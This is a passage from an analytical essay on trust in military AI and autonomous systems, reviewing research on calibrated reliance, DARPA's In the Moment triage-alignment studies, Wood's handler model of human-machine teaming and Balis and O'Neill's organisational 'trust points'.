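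They support this with a count from the 2020 research budgets of the Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA. The word "trust" appeared in 18 of 789 research components related to autonomy (2.3 percent) and in 11 of 287 related to AI (3.8 percent). In a footnote they add that many descriptions used related words, such as assurance, reliability and explainability, which they regard as elements of trust but not synonyms for it. Counting words is also weak evidence, because a study of how pilots react to warnings may never mention trust, and the description of a programme can mention trusted software even if the programme includes no research on users.

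Their argument combines three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that trust is a relation between a person and a system, so nobody can build it into the system. The second is that soldiers trust one another partly because of shared values and good faith, which are not part of reliability. The third is that an operator's trust depends on her unit, her commanders and the institutions behind them.

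### Can engineers build trust into a machine?

"Trust is not an innate trait of the system", according to a 2017 report by the Center for Naval Analyses that Konaev and colleagues quote. In an example from Wood's *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), an army fighting another army may trust a highly lethal drone because it reliably kills enemies, while peacekeepers may find the same drone untrustworthy because it is wrong for their mission.

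This claim is true almost by definition, but it is a weak objection to the technical approach. Engineers who promise to build trust into a truck mean that they will give it qualities that justify trust, not that the truck will contain an attitude. They can also reply that the driver's attitude hardly matters if she relies on the truck when it works and takes over when it doesn't.

Devitt (2018) points out that people rely on online services they do not trust, knowing that the companies may share their data. She suggests that studying reliance may be better than studying trust. An experiment by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, gives her some support. Participants could switch on automation themselves or accept a prompt to do so. Each 10 percent increase in their use of it was associated with a task score about one point higher. Neither their general trust in automation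 nor their trust at the time predicted how much they used it. A single experiment cannot rule out a link, but this one suggests that a commander would learn more by watching what her crews do than by giving them a questionnaire.

Calibrated reliance may well be all an operator needs. To achieve it, she has to know what the system can do today, in the current terrain and with the current software version. She can learn some of this by using the system, but she depends on other people for much of it.

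### When a weapon changes

Roff and Danks, in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, distinguish two types of trust, an idea they developed in a 2018 journal article. The simpler type requires only that something be predictable and reliable, as a good rifle is. The deeper type comes from knowing what someone values and believes and how they tend to act. For example, a sergeant may not know which wall a private will shelter behind, but still be sure that the private won't abandon a wounded friend.

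Roff and Danks argue that soldiers will need the deeper type of trust for any weapon that deserves to be called autonomous. Such a weapon recognises changes in its surroundings and plans beyond its immediate goal, so in a shifting battle it will do things its operators did not predict. People develop the deeper type of trust through repeated dealings with one another, but a battle is "a dangerous place to be figuring out the preferences and values" of a weapon that keeps adapting (quoted by Konaev and colleagues). If the weapon also learns from experience, that ability makes it useful in new surroundings but undermines the trust soldiers developed in it before.

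Roff and Danks distinguish planning from learning, and the two create different problems. A drone whose software is fixed may choose a surprising route, but its test results still apply. Suppose a drone retrains itself after every ten missions. After 300 missions without a failure, its crew has seen 30 versions for ten missions each. If nothing the crew learned about one version applied to the next, the ten missions with the current version would rule out only failure rates above 26 percent. Much of the behaviour probably carries over, but the crew cannot tell how much.

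An armed force can avoid this by freezing the software between tested updates, though the drone will adapt more slowly to the enemy. For weapons that learn, the argument is a strong reason to control when they learn, but it does not show that soldiers can never have good grounds for relying on them.

### Reliability and good faith

It is harder to say whether a weapon that can plan could also have anything like the private's loyalty. Wood explains that the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied the words people use to express trust and found that they fall into four groups. Reliable and capable make up performance trust, while sincere and ethical make up moral trust. People tend to judge machines on performance and other people on both.

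Wood compares two targeting systems. One reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but ignores nearby civilians. The other destroys fewer vehicles because it holds back when civilians are at risk. Wood thinks it is a mistake to rank them on a single scale of trustworthiness, because the first is better at hitting targets and the second is more ethical.

An engineer could answer that restraint is a requirement like any other. If the specification counts a strike that kills too many civilians as a failure, the cautious system becomes the more reliable of the two. This answer works only for situations that the people who wrote the specification foresaw. A commander most needs a subordinate who shares her purpose in the situations they did not foresee.

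Under mission command, armies leave such decisions to subordinates. NATO and the armies of Australia, the United States, Britain and Canada all list mutual trust among its principles. Hepworth and colleagues accept an earlier assessment that this principle does not apply to machines. A commander may become confident in a machine, but the machine cannot trust her in return. Hepworth and colleagues still want commanders to delegate authority to machines, within limits set by the commander's intent.

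This is less contradictory than it sounds, because some of the reasons for mutual trust disappear when the subordinate is a machine. A lieutenant who expects her colonel to blame her for every mistake will wait for orders and hide bad news. An autonomous truck has no career to protect and won't run away out of fear. But it also lacks the shame and concern for comrades that restrain people, and it may misread an order in a way no lieutenant would.

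Some writers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting machines at all. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that nobody needs to trust an AI because engineers can design it for accountability and people can answer for its failures. The legal scholar Tim McFarland says that people who speak of trusting AI accept some uncertainty about what it might "decide" to do, whereas lawyers ask whether responsible people can reliably guide its behaviour.

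Talk of trust can make a machine seem morally responsible for what it does. If a drone is said to have "betrayed" its crew, it is easy to forget the people who bought, tested and launched it. Balis and O'Neill avoid this by defining trust in AI as an expectation about how it will behave, without assuming that it has motives. On that definition, a convoy driver followed by an autonomous truck needs good faith from the company that reported the truck's test results and the officer who cleared it for the road, but not from the truck itself. The claim about values and good faith is right about what soldiers need, but wrong if it means that the machine must supply the good faith.

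### Matching an algorithm to a medic

DARPA has tried to give software something like a person's values. Its In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, covers decisions on which experts disagree, such as which of several wounded soldiers a medic should treat first. According to DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the programme's hypothesis is that a person will be more willing to delegate such decisions to an algorithm that is aligned with her.

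Researchers first have to find out how someone decides. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of triage scenarios in which no answer is simply correct, and each answer reflects a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. The scenarios test whether a language model can choose the answer that fits a given level of that attribute.

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains how the company's algorithm matches a decision to a person's profile. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and simple arithmetic selects the option closest to the profile. Suppose a medic scores 0.3 on a scale of how strongly she prioritizes searching for more casualties over treating the one in front of her. If the model rates staying at 0.1 and searching at 0.9, the options are 0.2 and 0.6 away from her score, so the algorithm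 chooses staying.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested the idea on 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured four attributes:

- how far a person puts searching for casualties ahead of treating them
- how far she protects herself
- how far she favours patients from her own unit
- how far she takes into account whether patients are to blame for what happened

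Participants then saw decisions by different AIs and rated their trust in each. When they had to pick between an AI aligned with them and a baseline AI, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time. That equals the target Kitware gives for the programme's second phase, up from 60 percent.

Alignment was much more weakly linked to the trust ratings, with a correlation of about 0.22, which means it accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large majority, and it does not measure how many medics would rather have made the decision themselves. When DARPA launched the programme, it planned a harder test, in which triage professionals would compare an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and a human colleague without knowing which was which.

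Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, ran a pilot study for the same programme with 263 civilians without medical training. When the AI made the same choice as a participant, the odds of a higher trust rating rose by 87 percent. Explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the AI. Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations reinforce trust rather than create it, which would help explain why they so often fail to make people more critical.

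These results show that engineers can influence the human side of trust to some extent, but not that the matched algorithm makes better decisions. When experts disagree and no answer is correct, agreement with a respected medic may be the best standard available, and an algorithm that copied her judgement would be useful if she were busy with another patient. But if there is a correct answer, an algorithm that matches her too closely will repeat her mistakes, and she will have no reason to notice them.

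Matching an algorithm to its user's preferences can increase trust while making the algorithm less trustworthy. One of the measured attributes is a preference for treating one's own unit first, and a medic who has it may well prefer an algorithm that does the same. However, the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who is treated first. Researchers can measure the medic's preference without recommending it, but if developers built it into an algorithm for the field, she would be trusting software that violated the Convention.

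Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the program's aim as aligning algorithms with "trusted humans" and using an alignment score to establish appropriate trust. The score can only do that if those people are good models to copy. Someone has to choose them and decide which of their preferences the software should leave out. These choices are pressing because the second phase, which began in April 2025, aims at delegation with no human in the loop.

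### Handlers and working dogs

Wood suggests changing the person's job instead of the machine's values. Soldiers trust dogs in combat without knowing how dogs think, because handlers train with the dogs and learn when they are likely to misbehave. Wood wants people who work with opaque AI to see themselves as handlers rather than users.

A handler would join the project while developers were still training the system. She would learn what data they used, watch the system make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could give her a task, but she would judge whether using the system was safe and lawful, and she would be responsible for what it did. Afterwards, she would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

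Comparing autonomous systems to working dogs works well for training. A hunting retriever and a guide dog will both fetch a ball, but the retriever charges over every obstacle, while the guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe. Someone who knew only that both dogs fetch would not expect this difference. Two drones that pass the same test may differ in the same way, and a person who has watched one of them fail many times will know things about it that its test score does not show. The comparison also keeps responsibility with people, since dogs are not held legally responsible for their actions.

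Wood acknowledges several ways in which the comparison between dogs and drones fails. A dog makes mistakes because it is afraid or excited, whereas software fails because of programming errors, jamming or corrupted data, so a handler has to watch for different signs. Unlike one dog's mistake, a software fault can appear in every drone that runs the same software. Soldiers may also become too attached to their robots. One brought a damaged bomb-disposal robot to a repair shop with tears in his eyes and asked whether the shop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, although one purpose of such robots is to spare soldiers that kind of risk.

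To limit attachment, Wood proposes pairing the handler with the software and loading the software into a vehicle shortly before use, so that the handler keeps the same partner if the vehicle is lost. This could also help one person supervise many vehicles, since what she learned about the software would apply to all of them.

Other differences are harder to fix. A frightened dog flattens its ears, but a network that is about to mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier may show no warning sign and assign high confidence to the wrong answer. An update can also change a drone overnight, while a dog stays much the same from day to day. Wood relies on the handler's "gut feelings" when there is no time to check, but war rarely gives people the feedback they need to develop good instincts.

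Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, which he takes as evidence that trust comes from familiarity more than from technical knowledge. Yet he concedes in a footnote that owners are not always as good as the psychologist at predicting what their animals will do, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. If familiarity makes people more trusting without making them better at prediction, it is likely to lead to overtrust.

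Wood offers the approach as a sketch, and researchers could test much of it. They could ask two groups to predict how a drone would behave in unfamiliar cases: handlers who had helped to train it, and operators who had only read its test report. If the handlers predicted its failures more accurately, their trust would be useful. If they were more confident but no more accurate, armed forces should keep them out of the decision to launch.

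### Parachutes and headquarters

A handler can join a system's training only if the armed force arranges it with the developer and then keeps her in the post. Balis and O'Neill consider the organisation the hardest part of trust in military AI, and arguably the most important. They divide the subject into five "trust points". The last column gives examples for a convoy truck.

| Trust point | What people have to trust | Example |
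|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The decision to use AI for this purpose | Supply roads are a suitable place for uncrewed trucks |
| Data | The information the system uses | The map is current and the enemy has not falsified it |
| Process | How the system, and the people around it, handle the data | The route planner works and the technicians maintain it properly |
| Output | The result | The recommended road is passable |
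| Organisation | The wider structure in which people use the system | Staff pass on reports of faults and retrain crews |

Balis and O'Neill say that trust at these five points multiplies, so if it is zero at one point, overall trust is zero. Five scores of 0.9 would multiply to only 0.59. But since the paper provides no scale for measuring trust at each point, the multiplication is only a metaphor. It is still useful as a warning to armed forces not to expect an excellent route planner to make up for a map that nobody trusts.

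A good example of the human side of trust, from an interview with a retired French colonel, involves no AI. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in them. The army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed, and confidence recovered.

The jump was almost worthless as a test of the machine, because the supervisor would land safely 99.9 percent of the time even if one parachute in 1,000 failed. But he knew the machine better than the paratroopers did, and having to jump gave him a strong reason to stop it if he had any doubts. Because the parachute was chosen at random, he could not prepare a special one for himself. The rule probably made him more careful, so it may have improved the parachutes, and it also gave the paratroopers evidence of his good faith, which increased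 their trust.

Balis and O'Neill describe transitive trust, in which people trust a machine because they trust someone who knows it. They expect it to weaken as AI spreads and fewer users know the designers. A drone operator, for example, will probably never meet the engineer who trained her drone's network. Independent testers and honest records of faults can substitute for knowing the engineer, but only if the operator has reason to believe them.

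Command matters too, because an officer can misuse even a reliable system. Balis and O'Neill note that commanders sometimes demand new intelligence when a report contradicts what they already think. With an AI planner, an officer could keep changing the assumptions until it recommended the road he preferred. Balis and O'Neill call for commanders who know enough to challenge their software as well as work with it, and recommend rethinking officers' careers and the size, location and membership of headquarters. These proposals draw on interviews and earlier research, and armed forces would need to test them in exercises to find out whether they improve decisions.

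An organisation influences how far its members trust a machine, even a dependable one. The F-16's ground-collision system is the best case for the technical view that dependable machines earn trust through use, whatever the organisation does. Yet squadron pilots came to trust it years after its test record was clean, and with considerable help from the Air Force. Training also taught the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust their system more than it deserved. Of the three claims, the one about units, commanders and institutions therefore has the best evidence. It also strengthens the case for good engineering, because an organisation that teaches soldiers to trust a poor machine makes them less safe.

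Armed forces also have their own reasons for wanting trust. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) observes that they need it from their personnel, the public and allies. It argues that talk of trustworthy systems pushes aside the questions of whom those systems are used against and why. A crew's trust in a drone can be justified even if their country should not be fighting the war.

Even on the narrower question of whether the drone works, an armed force can raise trust by correcting faults or, with less effort, by publicising successes. Both approaches may produce the same questionnaire scores. Soldiers can tell which one was used only if their commanders report failures as well as successes.
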